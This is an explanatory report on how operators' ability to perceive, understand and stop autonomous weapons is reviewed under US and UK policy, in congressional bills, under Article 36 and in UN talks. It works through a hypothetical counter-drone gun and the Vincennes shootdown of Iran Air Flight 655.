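# Human-machine interaction review in the development of autonomous weapons

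## What operators of autonomous weapons do, and what a review examines

An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator once someone has activated it. Navies have had such weapons since about 1980, mostly as a last defence against incoming missiles, and newer kinds have appeared during the war in Ukraine. All of them still depend on people, who decide to deploy the weapon, switch it on, watch a screen while it runs and, if the design allows, stop it. A human-machine interaction review examines, before a military develops or fields the weapon, whether those people can perceive, understand and control what it does.

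### Autonomous, operator-supervised and semi-autonomous weapons

The working definitions come from *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that sets American policy on the subject. A weapon is autonomous if it selects the target itself. It is semi-autonomous if an operator has already selected an individual target or one specific group, such as a particular flight of aircraft, and the weapon only tracks it, times the shot or homes in on it. A type of target does not count as a specific group, so a munition that searches for any tank of a given model is autonomous even though a person chose the model. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can watch its engagements and stop them before the damage becomes unacceptable.

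The usual example of a supervised weapon is the Phalanx, a large Gatling gun that the US Navy has carried on its ships since 1980. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive in 2023, explains that a person normally controls the gun directly. When more missiles or aircraft arrive than a person can track, the operator switches on an automatic mode, which engages them faster than a human could.

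*Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* gives a missile that attacks radars as an example of a semi-autonomous weapon. A pilot believes that an enemy radar is a legitimate target and fires. After flying some distance, the missile turns on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. Nobody supervises the missile after launch or can call it back if the radar turns out to be on the roof of a school. A semi-autonomous weapon can therefore leave its operator with less control in the final seconds than an autonomous weapon such as the Phalanx, a gun that its operator can still switch off.

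It is harder to identify with confidence a fielded weapon that selects its own targets with nobody able to intervene. The most likely candidate is Russia's V2U drone. In *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande call the V2U fully autonomous and write that Russia is already fielding such systems. They also write that no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning autonomy aboard the drone itself. The two statements are compatible if end-to-end autonomy also requires planning a route, navigating without GPS and choosing how to strike. The directive requires only that the weapon select and engage targets. Some Ukrainian attack drones are close to the boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous. When jamming cuts the pilot's link in the last kilometre, the drone continues alone. Under the directive,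 it is semi-autonomous if the pilot had already chosen the target vehicle, and autonomous if the drone picks one from a stored library of permitted targets.

Other definitions of autonomous weapons are narrower or broader. In *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, to the UK Parliament, Enemark notes that the British government has used a much stricter one, under which an autonomous system can understand higher-level intent and decide on a course of action without depending on human oversight. The Phalanx would not qualify. CSIS would widen the category to include software that assigns targets to other weapons. That would matter to a review because the "operator" would then include a commander reading a dashboard, and Schneider sees more risk in over-trusted dashboards than in killer drones. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for an update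 and complains that no one can agree on what the term means. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to issue an update, so anyone who relies on the 2023 wording should check whether it has been replaced.

### One engagement, from sensor to feedback

Suppose a gun defends a fuel depot, with staff on duty, against small drones. The gun has a radar, a camera and software that labels some of the objects it tracks as hostile. One operator sits at its screen. Birds and the depot's own inspection drones fly in the same airspace.

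What the operator can know and change varies from one step of an engagement to the next. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, gives three properties to look for: whether the operator can observe the system's status, predict its behaviour and influence it.

The engagement starts with a radar echo, which the operator never sees in raw form. The operator can know whether the radar is working and which sectors it covers, and can point the camera somewhere else. Operators value control over the sensor highly. Puscas cites studies of reconnaissance drones which found that operators wanted to "fly the camera". Designers responded with interfaces that removed direct control of the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw.

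Software then joins successive echoes into a track, the system's continuing record of one detected object, with its position, movement and assigned identity. The software may mistakenly swap the identities of two drones that cross paths, or add a bird's echoes to the track of a drone that has just landed. The operator sees a symbol moving smoothly over a map, and will probably miss the error unless the display also shows how old the last echo is. An operator who does notice can simply delete the track and let the radar start again.

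Next the classifier compares the object's size, speed and flight path with patterns from its training data, and labels the track hostile if the match is close enough. The operator sees the label and perhaps a score, but usually no reasons. To judge the label, the operator needs a mental model, an understanding of how the system works and what it will do. For example, an operator who knows that the training data included few fixed-wing drones will check any label on one more carefully. The operator can overrule a label manually or, before the shift starts, mark out a corridor in which the gun may not fire.

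Once the track reaches the display, most of what the operator knows about the sky comes from the interface, which consists of the displays, alerts and controls through which operator and weapon exchange information and commands. Situation awareness means perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. Puscas takes these three levels from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, and an operator at the depot can easily reach one without reaching the next. The operator may perceive a red symbol north of the fence without understanding that it lies on the inspection drones' usual route home, or may understand that but not anticipate that it will soon turn towards the landing pad. The operator can zoom, filter the symbols or call up the camera picture, but each of these takes time.

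The operator now has to judge whether the label is right. The label is hostile, but the flight schedule has an inspection drone due back at about this minute, and the camera picture is blurred. Accepting the label without weighing the schedule would be automation bias, which means following a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong, or missing something because the machine did not report it. An operator who never looks for an attacking drone because it was never labeled makes the second kind of error. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's output when relying on it would give better results, as an operator might after an embarrassing false alarm the week before. Calibrated reliance is relying on the machine when it is likely to be right and overriding it when it is likely to be wrong. A moderate amount of trust does not guarantee calibrated reliance, because an operator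 who overrides one label in ten may be overriding the wrong one.

The operator's command depends on how the gun is set up. Under consent control, the gun fires only after the operator approves the engagement. Under veto control, it fires unless the operator stops it in time, so it will fire even if the operator is looking the other way. The setting also determines how the gun is classified. It is semi-autonomous under consent control, because the operator selects every target, and an operator-supervised autonomous weapon under veto control. A gun under consent control is still classified as semi-autonomous if its operator approves every prompt without looking.

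Once the gun fires, the operator can cut the burst short but cannot recall the rounds in the air. When the drone's symbol then disappears, the drone may have been destroyed, or the radar may have lost it behind a storage tank. Puscas describes the interface as a loop of input and output, in which the operator might enter coordinates and get back the system's own coordinates and an estimate of collateral damage. At the depot, the output has to show the gun's state as well as what happened to the target. If the gun is still in veto control and a second track has just turned red, another engagement is already under way, and an operator still wondering about the first drone has less time to stop it.

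### Machine performance and joint performance

Engineers could measure the machine performance of the depot gun's classifier without an operator, by running it on recorded tracks and calculating its accuracy from the wrong labels. Human factors integration, a British defence approach, starts by asking whether particular people, with the equipment and training they have, can do their jobs to a set standard in agreed conditions, as slides from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE, 2016) roughly put it. The answer describes the joint performance of people and machine, which can be poor even when the classifier is accurate.

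A little algebra shows why. Suppose one of the depot's own drones is flying home. Let $e$ be the chance that the gun labels it hostile. Let $m$ be the chance that the gun then fires, because the operator approves the wrong label or fails to stop the shot. And let $w$ be the chance that the operator orders fire on the drone even though the gun has not labelled it hostile. The chance that the gun fires on a friendly drone is

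$$P = em + (1-e)w$$

The classifier test measures $e$ but not $m$ or $w$, and the engineers can't assume that $m$ stays the same when $e$ changes. If they halve the error rate, and operators who now see few mistakes check so much less carefully that $m$ more than doubles, then $P$ goes up and the better classifier has made the depot's drones less safe. Endsley calls the underlying problem the automation conundrum. As Puscas explains it, the more reliable the automation, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over when they have to. Only a test with operators can show whether the effect is large enough to cancel out an improvement in a given weapon.

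Conversely, a mediocre classifier might be acceptable under the formula if operators catch nearly all of its mistakes, but to do that they need time and some independent evidence.

In 1988 the crew of the US warship *Vincennes*, which carried the Aegis combat system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a commercial airliner. Puscas attributes the misidentification to a poorly designed interface. The display was overly complex, and the controllers wrongly thought the airliner was descending towards them. They were also too confident in Aegis to challenge its identification of the aircraft. Testing the radar alone would not have revealed the problems with the display or the crew's overconfidence.

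### Where the review takes place

Several offices share the work of human-machine interaction review, and no government or international body appears to use that phrase as the name of a procedure. The phrase does not occur in the American directive, although the Department of Defense lists "faulty human-machine interaction" among the causes of weapon failure, along with jamming and coding errors.

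In the United States, the military service that develops the weapon starts by setting the interface requirements. For the depot gun, these have to state that the screen must always show whether the gun is in consent or veto control. Human-factors engineers then design the interface to meet the requirements. Puscas describes an iterative method in which the engineers study the users, try something out on them and change it, beginning before an interface exists. One set of Pentagon officials oversees developmental testing. Another sets the standards for the operational test, in which representative users work with the system under realistic conditions, and a third makes policy on training.

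The directive requires senior officials to review and approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, when they must be satisfied with the interface and the training. The Phalanx is exempt because it is purely defensive, and the depot gun would probably be exempt for the same reason. Horowitz argues that the existing processes are enough to keep such systems safe. If he is right, the ordinary tests will reveal a confusing screen, but only if someone has designed them to check for one.

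British practice is similar. Human factors integration was already Ministry of Defence policy when INCOSE published its slides. The ministry's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) includes "human centricity" among the principles of its general rules for AI, alongside safety and assurance. The *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* describes the UK's existing legal, safety and regulatory regimes as robust, and adds that officials are assessing how these may need to evolve.

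When so many offices share the work, each can approve its own part without anyone having checked the whole. There are some signs of gaps in oversight. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers a survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, some of them for identifying targets. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, conducted the survey. Six of the ten said that their teams had identified risks in operational use. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The sample is small, since the Pentagon has more than 300 such projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

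Counter-drone weapons are now moving fastest. In September 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, signed a memo to speed up their approval. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he reissued it in November. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, he wants quicker decisions on authority to operate and connect, radio spectrum, weapons safety and legality. The list includes no separate approval for human-machine interaction. He does say that delivering a system counts as success only if operators can use it lawfully and safely, with the right personnel and training in place. But the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, so a reviewer worried about a rearranged screen or a less experienced crew would first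 have to argue that this was such a change.

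## What the rules require before development and fielding

The counter-drone memo is about how fast American officials approve a weapon. Most of what they must check about its operators comes from the 2023 directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon can rewrite without Congress because it is policy, not statute. The directive covers both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, so the depot gun must meet its rules on design, training and testing in both consent control and veto control.

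The central rule is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The glossary defines "operator", "failure" and "fielding", but not "appropriate". No clause requires a person to approve each shot.

### Interface, training and testing

The Department of Defense requires the interface to be easy for trained operators to understand, to give transparent feedback on the system's status, and to provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. One way to make it easy to understand is to show which actions the operators have to perform and which the system will perform. At the depot, a screen that met these requirements would show that the gun is in veto control, that it is about to fire at a particular track, and that the operator's only task is to stop it if the label is wrong.

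The word "trained" allows designers, for example, to leave a confusing symbol on the screen and explain it in the course. A fair test of the interface therefore needs people with the same training as the depot's future crew, not the engineers who built it. The rule on status covers what the gun is doing but does not clearly extend to how reliable the hostile label is. Another clause calls for technologies and data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit and explain, but those people could be maintenance staff reading the logs a week later.

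A separate rule confines each engagement to the time, area and other conditions that the commander and operator intended. If the weapon can't finish within them, it must break off or get further input from the operator. Suppose an attacking drone leaves the depot's airspace while the gun is firing and heads for a public road. Breaking off is simple. If the designers prefer to have the gun ask the operator, the operator has to decide during the engagement, and a reviewer would have to check that the time left is enough.

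The services must certify that operators have learned enough about the system to exercise appropriate judgment and use it lawfully. They must also review the training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand what the autonomy can and can't do under realistic conditions, including when an enemy is trying to fool it. The depot's crew, for example, would have to learn that an attacker may fly a drone along the inspection drones' usual route home. The certificate records that someone has had the training, but the directive prescribes no way to find out whether that person came away with an accurate mental model of the system.

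All these weapons need realistic developmental and operational tests, regardless of how the military buys them, and testers have to look for unanticipated emergent behaviour. Changes made after the initial operational test need testing too. The testing rules on operating states are probably the most useful for a human-machine interaction review. If the depot gun's makers add a setting that automatically switches the gun from consent to veto control whenever more than four hostile tracks appear, they have created a new state and a new transition between states. The director of operational testing can order separate tests of the new state, and the new transition may require a fresh operational test of the whole system.

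For software, though, the directive favours automated tools such as simulation wherever feasible. A simulation can easily confirm that the stop command still reaches the gun after an update, but not that operators can still find the stop button.

The directive sets no maximum rate of mistaken engagements, minimum number of test operators or minimum time for stopping a shot. It has the under secretary for research and engineering oversee minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for the autonomy's performance. In the formula for the depot's own drones, an official could limit $e$, the classifier's error rate, and still have no limit on $P$, the chance that the gun fires on a friendly drone once the operator's errors are included.

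### The two senior reviews

Three officials conduct each senior review, and all three must approve the weapon. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering before formal development, and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. The table lists the operator-related points on which they need evidence.

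| Point | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design includes the capabilities needed for it in the planned use | The developers have demonstrated that the system, interface, doctrine and training allow it |
| Interface | No separate item | Trained operators can readily understand it, see the system's status and switch functions on and off |
| Training | No separate item | Operators and commanders have adequate, periodically reviewed training and use it |
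| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions | Tests have assessed performance under realistic conditions |
| Later changes | No separate item | Someone is monitoring changes in the environment, the data and the way people use the weapon |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

Before formal development, officials can approve a design and a set of plans without seeing any results from operators, although some results could often be available. Formal development begins at a set milestone for the largest programmes, and for others only after a preliminary design review. Horowitz stresses that the directive places no limits on research, prototyping or experiments before that point. A developer may well have tested a mock-up of the screen with a dozen soldiers by then, but nothing obliges the developer to bring the findings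 to the review. An official who wanted them would have to argue that nobody can verify that a design allows human judgment in its planned use until somebody has tried it.

The fielding review is stricter because it requires a demonstration, but it is loose about what counts as one. Suppose a weapon's makers recruit six experienced instructors, who stop every mistaken engagement in an afternoon of trials. That would arguably satisfy the wording, but it would be weak evidence about how a tired crew would perform in its first month, when the training and the interface matter most. A careful official would ask who the operators were, how many wrong labels they faced, and how often they failed to stop the weapon. The director of operational testing is best placed to answer but isn't one of the officials who approve the weapon, although the director's office has a representative on the working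 group that advises them.

A weapon that has passed senior review must go through it again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. The list does not include changes to the interface or the crew. If a service redesigned an approved weapon's screen, or gave one operator the work of two, it would have to test the change under the general rules, but the change alone would not require another senior review. This omission is serious because either change could affect how many mistakes operators catch, even if the classifier stayed the same.

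### Exemptions and the waiver

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend a staffed installation, or a vehicle or ship with people aboard, against objects arriving too fast or in too great a number;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels against objects;
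- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.

The depot gun has an autonomous mode because it can switch to veto control, so it doesn't qualify for the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons. It falls under the exemption for defending installations instead, because it shoots at drones rather than people and protects a fixed, staffed site. It would no longer qualify if the army moved it to an unstaffed depot or aimed it at the people launching the drones. Commanders need specific approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside its exemption.

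The exemption also depends on how quickly the operator can react. If the gun fires too soon after its warning for a typical operator to stop it, it is doubtful that the gun is operator-supervised. But an official has to decide whether a weapon is exempt before formal development, when there may be no data on reaction times. The Pentagon's acquisition rules must require programmes to document the decision at that point and again before fielding, which at least gives them a chance to correct a mistake.

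An exempt gun still has to meet the rules on interfaces, training and testing, but three senior officials do not have to verify that it has met them.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials involved in the senior reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. The waiver clause covers the requirement for senior approval and the list of things to verify, but it does not mention the separate sections that require an understandable interface, trained operators and realistic tests. On a plain reading, a weapon with a waiver must still meet those requirements, and the service that urgently wants it becomes the main judge of whether it does.

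Congress has gradually required the Pentagon to disclose more about waivers. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, trace the changes through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive. The 2025 act requires annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, including any that received a waiver. Under section 1061 of the 2026 act, the Pentagon must notify the committees in writing within 30 days of each waiver, with an unclassified account of the weapon, the reason and the expected duration. One weakness, Basumallik and colleagues point out, is that the Pentagon doesn't have to send another notice if a waiver outlasts its expected duration. The notice also doesn't have to cover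 what is known about the operators.

### The dispute over "appropriate" judgment

Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, published its objections three weeks after the directive took effect. Its main objection is that neither this version nor the 2012 one explains what level of judgment is appropriate or who decides. The group prefers "meaningful human control" and noted that the new version drops several references to control. A Pentagon official told campaigners that the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgment. Human Rights Watch replies that control covers the physical act as well as the mental one. The difference might matter in the depot example, where an operator who correctly judges that a track is the inspection drone but presses stop half a second too late has exercised judgment without having control.

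Horowitz does not answer the group by name, but he defends the choice of words. He explains human judgment as an informed decision by an accountable person before the use of force. He imagines a future air-to-air missile with an AI seeker, fired where jamming has cut communications. A commander has authorized the attack and an operator launches the missile, which then finds its own target, and nobody can overrule it. Existing radar-guided missiles work much like this, and a rule that demanded supervision until impact would exclude them too. American governments have opposed "meaningful human control" for this reason. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, whom Basumallik and colleagues quote, similarly reads the directive as requiring people to be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not to control it manually.

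Horowitz is right about what the directive requires, but officials sometimes describe it differently. In *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV about a targeting doctrine revised in April 2026, a Pentagon official says that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may describe current practice, but the directive does not use the phrase "human in the loop", and Horowitz writes that his colleagues left it out on purpose.

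His defence is less convincing on the missing definition. The missile example shows that the appropriate level must vary by weapon, but not that officials can't define it for each one. For the missile, the standard might be that pilots know, before launch, what else the seeker could mistake for its target. For the depot gun, it might be that operators stop a stated share of mistaken engagements in the time available. Without such a standard, two officials could disagree about whether a weapon passed the same trial and have no way to settle it.

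Human Rights Watch also objects to the waiver and to secrecy. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. When the group asked in January 2023 whether any had gone through it since, an official declined to discuss individual weapons. Horowitz argues that the reviews add two rounds of scrutiny to the checks that every weapon gets, using a simple checklist of existing rules, and that they can increase operators' trust in the weapons that pass. He could be right in principle, but a review adds scrutiny only when a weapon goes through it, and the public can't tell how many have. The newer reporting laws help members of the defence committees most.

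Some of the group's criticisms of the wording are weaker. The directive now calls for "sufficient confidence" that weapons are robust, where the 2012 version sought to "ensure" it. The group objects to this change, but the new wording is more accurate because no test could ensure robustness, though it leaves open how much confidence is sufficient. The new definition of an "unintended engagement" includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage. The group omits that part when quoting the definition, and worries that it covers force against the wrong target but not unintended harm to civilians nearby.

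### The revision of the directive in 2026

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. It puts speed first. Hegseth lists test and evaluation among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers", and writes that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". He also creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute.

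Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) contends that this memo "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate levels of human judgment. The public text doesn't support that claim, since it mentions neither the directive nor human judgment and repeals nothing by name. The memo has a classified annex, so outsiders can't completely rule out a repeal. But in June the president ordered an update of the directive, which would be odd if its central rule had already been removed.

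The memo could still weaken the directive in practice. Because the directive is policy, not statute, the new board could in principle waive its rules on testing and interfaces, which the directive's own waiver clause does not cover. The board could not waive the duty to report to Congress, which is required by law. The strategy also encourages constant field experiments in which operators use AI and feedback comes "within days not years". That could be very good for interface design, because engineers would quickly learn what confuses people. It could also make it harder to tell when a weapon has been fielded. Under the directive, a prototype counts as fielded if it is in operational use but not if it is in an experiment, and a commander who keeps an experimental weapon running on a real base might not notice when its use has become operational.

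The June 5 order to rewrite the directive within 90 days is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also requires a review every year afterward. The new directive must ensure the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command. It must also fit the memorandum's general policy, which combines removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" with rigorous testing and AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. That is close to what a supervisor of the depot gun needs, provided the drafters mean that the operator can do this in practice, not merely that there is a stop button. The memorandum does not use the phrase "human judgment".

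A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a fast rewrite could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He worried about changes that would compress testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. He also argued that an enemy might provoke an accident with a hastily fielded weapon to get the host country to close its bases to American forces. This is a good reason to test operators against deception as well as ordinary errors. But none of his six questions was about interfaces or training.

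The 90 days ran out on September 3. It is unclear whether Hegseth has issued a new directive, and until one appears, the 2023 text remains the reference for the requirements. If he has changed it, the 2024 act requires the department to brief the defence committees within 30 days, so some members of Congress may learn of the change before the public does.

Hegseth reissued the counter-drone memo on November 5. According to Vincent, the corrected copy sends completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the legal adviser of the counter-drone task force, instead of through a deputy general counsel as the earlier version did. It also drops a line under which that deputy would have helped coordinate a "fielding review". A footnote describes the changes as removing references to the deputy, and they are weak grounds for inferring that Hegseth has abolished any review.

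The September provisions probably matter more to a gun like the depot's, which is exempt from the senior review and depends on the ordinary ones. ExecutiveGov reports that lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of getting the information they need. Approvers are to give interim or conditional approval when testing points to low or manageable risk. They must also use test results that another service or agency has already accepted, to speed up approval for commanders facing the same threat. This makes sense for the radar, since one that picks up small drones for the navy will probably pick them up for the army. Results about operators don't transfer as easily. If navy crews of three learned to catch the gun's mistakes over several months, their record is a poor guide to how one soldier with a week's training will do, even on identical hardware. The November version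 also requires officials to record a delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". Someone who delays approval of a gun to get better evidence about its operators will therefore have to explain the delay, but nobody has to record the risk of approving it without that evidence.

### Bills in Congress

Three proposals would put some of these rules into law or require the Pentagon to write new ones. The most detailed is in the Senate's defence authorization bill for fiscal year 2027, S.4784. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Armed Services Committee finished its draft on June 10. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and defines it in more detail. Weapons would have to allow human supervision, provide a way to intervene or terminate, include fail-safe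 mechanisms for manual control, and give the people in charge adequate monitoring data. They would also have to record the data and logic behind target selection.

If those conditions apply to every autonomous weapon, the Senate text goes well beyond the directive, which allows a missile that nobody can recall. Horowitz's air-to-air missile could meet them only with difficulty. The depot gun would meet most of them easily, and its operators would benefit from the rule on monitoring data, which could cover the age of a radar echo or the reasons for a label. The draft would also put the existing senior reviews into law, set criteria for testing, and create a repository of incidents. Much of the testing would fall to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds. As Basumallik and colleagues note, the Senate draft does not directly address the directive's waiver, so it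 is unclear whether the waiver would survive. If the reviews became law without a waiver, the Barrier Removal Board could not set them aside either.

Section 1513 of the House bill is less demanding. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, including the directive. The update would have to preserve human command responsibility and include procedures for identifying who is responsible for authorizing, supervising and terminating the use of force. Identifying those people would help investigators after an accident, but it would not show that they could see what the weapon was doing or had time to stop it.

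Senator Mark Kelly's bill, S.4682, which he developed with Representative Suhas Subramanyam, comes closest to what a human-machine interaction review needs, because it calls for published benchmarks of human-machine team performance. The directive has officials check the machine, the interface and the training, whereas a benchmark of the team would measure something like $P$ directly. Publication would also partly answer the complaint about secrecy. However, an enemy could learn from the figures when operators are likely to fail, and developers might design for the benchmark and neglect conditions it leaves out. The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate committee included substantial parts of Kelly's bill in its own text.

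Basumallik and colleagues compared the House and Senate texts in July, when both were still committee drafts, and warned that the final wording could differ substantially. The reporting duties in the 2024, 2025 and 2026 acts are law, but the supervision requirements, the House's procedures and Kelly's benchmarks were proposals at that stage.

### Legal reviews, British policy and the operator's liability

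Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United Kingdom is a party to the protocol. Although the United States is not, its policy requires legal reviews, and the directive extends them to modifications of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

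A legal review of an autonomous weapon often needs to consider the operators as well as the weapon, although Article 36 does not mention operators or interfaces. If the depot gun were used near an airfield where civilians fly light aircraft, the army's ability to direct its fire at military targets would depend partly on the classifier and partly on whether operators stop the gun when the classifier is wrong. A lawyer who approves the gun because "the operator can always intervene" is making an assumption about $m$, the chance that the gun fires after a wrong label, and needs test results to support it. The protocol prescribes no method for obtaining those results and doesn't oblige states to publish their reviews. Under the American ten-day target, it matters a great deal whether someone has put operator trials on the list of required information before the ten days begin.

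British policy covers some of what Article 36 leaves out. The Ministry of Defence's AI principles, which JSP 936 turns into rules for its projects, call for clearly defined means of human control throughout a system's life. They also require designers to build in ways for the relevant people to understand the system and its outputs. JSP 936 applies to AI throughout British defence, including in defensive weapons, whereas the depot gun would be exempt from the American senior review because it is defensive. But the British principles are about as vague as the American directive on how much control or understanding is enough.

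The quality of the interface can also affect whether an operator has committed a crime. Under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, most war crimes require intent and knowledge, and a mistake of fact excuses a person if it removes that mental element. Suppose an operator near the airfield approves an attack on a light aircraft because the screen labels it a hostile drone. If automation bias led the operator to believe the label sincerely, the operator did not intend to attack civilians. Even gross carelessness is generally not enough for a conviction under the statute. A more persuasive interface may therefore make it harder to hold operators criminally responsible for mistaken attacks.

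That does not excuse everyone who follows a machine. An operator who has seen the gun mislabel light aircraft all week, and who approves the next label after hearing the pilot on the radio, will have trouble claiming an honest mistake. Under the statute, a military commander can be responsible for subordinates' crimes that the commander should have known about, but only if a subordinate committed a crime, and an operator's sincere mistake may mean that there was none. Evidence from a human-machine interaction review could matter in both cases. If trials showed that operators rarely questioned a hostile label, and operators learned this in training, a court would have a better idea of what they knew about the risk. If nobody told them about the trial results, the fault lies with people higher up, whom criminal law has more difficulty reaching.

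### Negotiations at the United Nations

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In 2019 its members endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles. Under one of them, human-machine interaction, at whatever stage of a weapon's life it occurs, should ensure that the weapon's use complies with international law. How much interaction is needed depends on the operational context and the capabilities of the whole system. This principle is compatible with both sides of the American dispute, since Horowitz could point to the pilot's decision before launch and Human Rights Watch to the need for control afterwards.

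In 2023 the members asked a group of government experts to formulate elements of a possible instrument by consensus and report to a review conference in 2026. By 2025 the group's draft referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American term, "judgement", with "control", a word the Pentagon had been removing from its own policy. "Context-appropriate" has the same problem as "appropriate", since someone still has to decide what the context calls for. Because the group works by consensus, a single government can keep a stricter standard out of the text.

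Many governments want to go further. Human Rights Watch counted more than 70 countries in 2023 that regarded a treaty with prohibitions and restrictions as necessary, while the United States preferred voluntary commitments. In March 2026, Human Rights Watch urged the governments meeting in Geneva to strengthen the draft. Its proposal would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those that operate without meaningful human control, and would regulate the rest. The depot gun shoots only at drones, so its legality under that proposal would depend on whether the operator's control is meaningful. The proposal does not specify how many seconds the operator must have, or how many mistakes the operator must catch, for control to count as meaningful.

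## How interface design shapes what operators perceive

The American directive requires an interface that trained operators can easily understand, but designers decide what information it shows. By the time a track appears on the depot gun's screen, they have chosen which sensor readings to include, how to combine them and which to put first. These choices save the operator a lot of work, but they can also leave out a fact that would have stopped a mistaken shot.

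### What a display leaves out

Some operators still have to combine data from separate sensors themselves. An article in Small Wars Journal describes counter-drone crews who have radar on one screen, radio detection on another and video elsewhere, each with its own map symbols, alert rules and update rate. The usual remedy is a single screen showing tracks that software has fused from several sensors. The University of Nebraska Omaha describes a project that includes a mock-up of such a screen, with confidence scores for the threat labels.

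Fusion makes it harder to notice when sensors disagree. Suppose the depot's software averages two estimates of the chance that a track is hostile. For one track, the radar gives 0.9 and the camera 0.2, so the average is 0.55. For another, both sensors give 0.55. The operator sees the same score and the same red symbol for both, although the two tracks call for different responses. A conflict between sensors is a reason to look at the camera picture right away, whereas two middling scores may only mean that the object is still too far away for either sensor to identify it.

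A single identity label omits the probabilities behind it. "Hostile" could mean a 97% chance that the track is an attacking drone, or a 52% chance, with a 40% chance that it is one of the depot's own inspection drones and an 8% chance that it is a bird. Checking the flight schedule is well worth the time in the second case and probably not in the first, but an operator who sees only the label can't tell the two cases apart.

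Numbers can mislead operators if they come without a trend. A drone at 60 metres may be climbing away from a depot or diving at its fuel tanks. An operator who sees only "60 m" has to remember the previous figure or wait for the next one to tell which.

Old data mislead operators when displayed as if they were current. If echoes stop arriving, tracking software may keep moving the symbol along the target's last known course. A drone that flies at 15 metres per second and has returned no echo for 6 seconds could be anywhere within 90 metres of where it was last detected, but the symbol still marks a single point.

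Screen space limits how many alerts an operator can see at once. If the newest alert always goes to the top of the list, a flock of birds that triggers six alerts can push the alert for a real attack off the bottom of the screen.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On July 3, 1988, the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's computers had taped the radar data and many of the operators' button presses, so the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) could compare the system's second-by-second record with what the crew reported.

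The *Vincennes* was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, 27 minutes late. Iran's air force also used the airport. The pilot stayed inside his assigned air corridor, climbed steadily and transmitted a civilian identification code throughout. About seven minutes after take-off, two missiles hit the aircraft at 13,500 feet. By then several of the ship's crew believed it was an F-14 fighter descending towards them.

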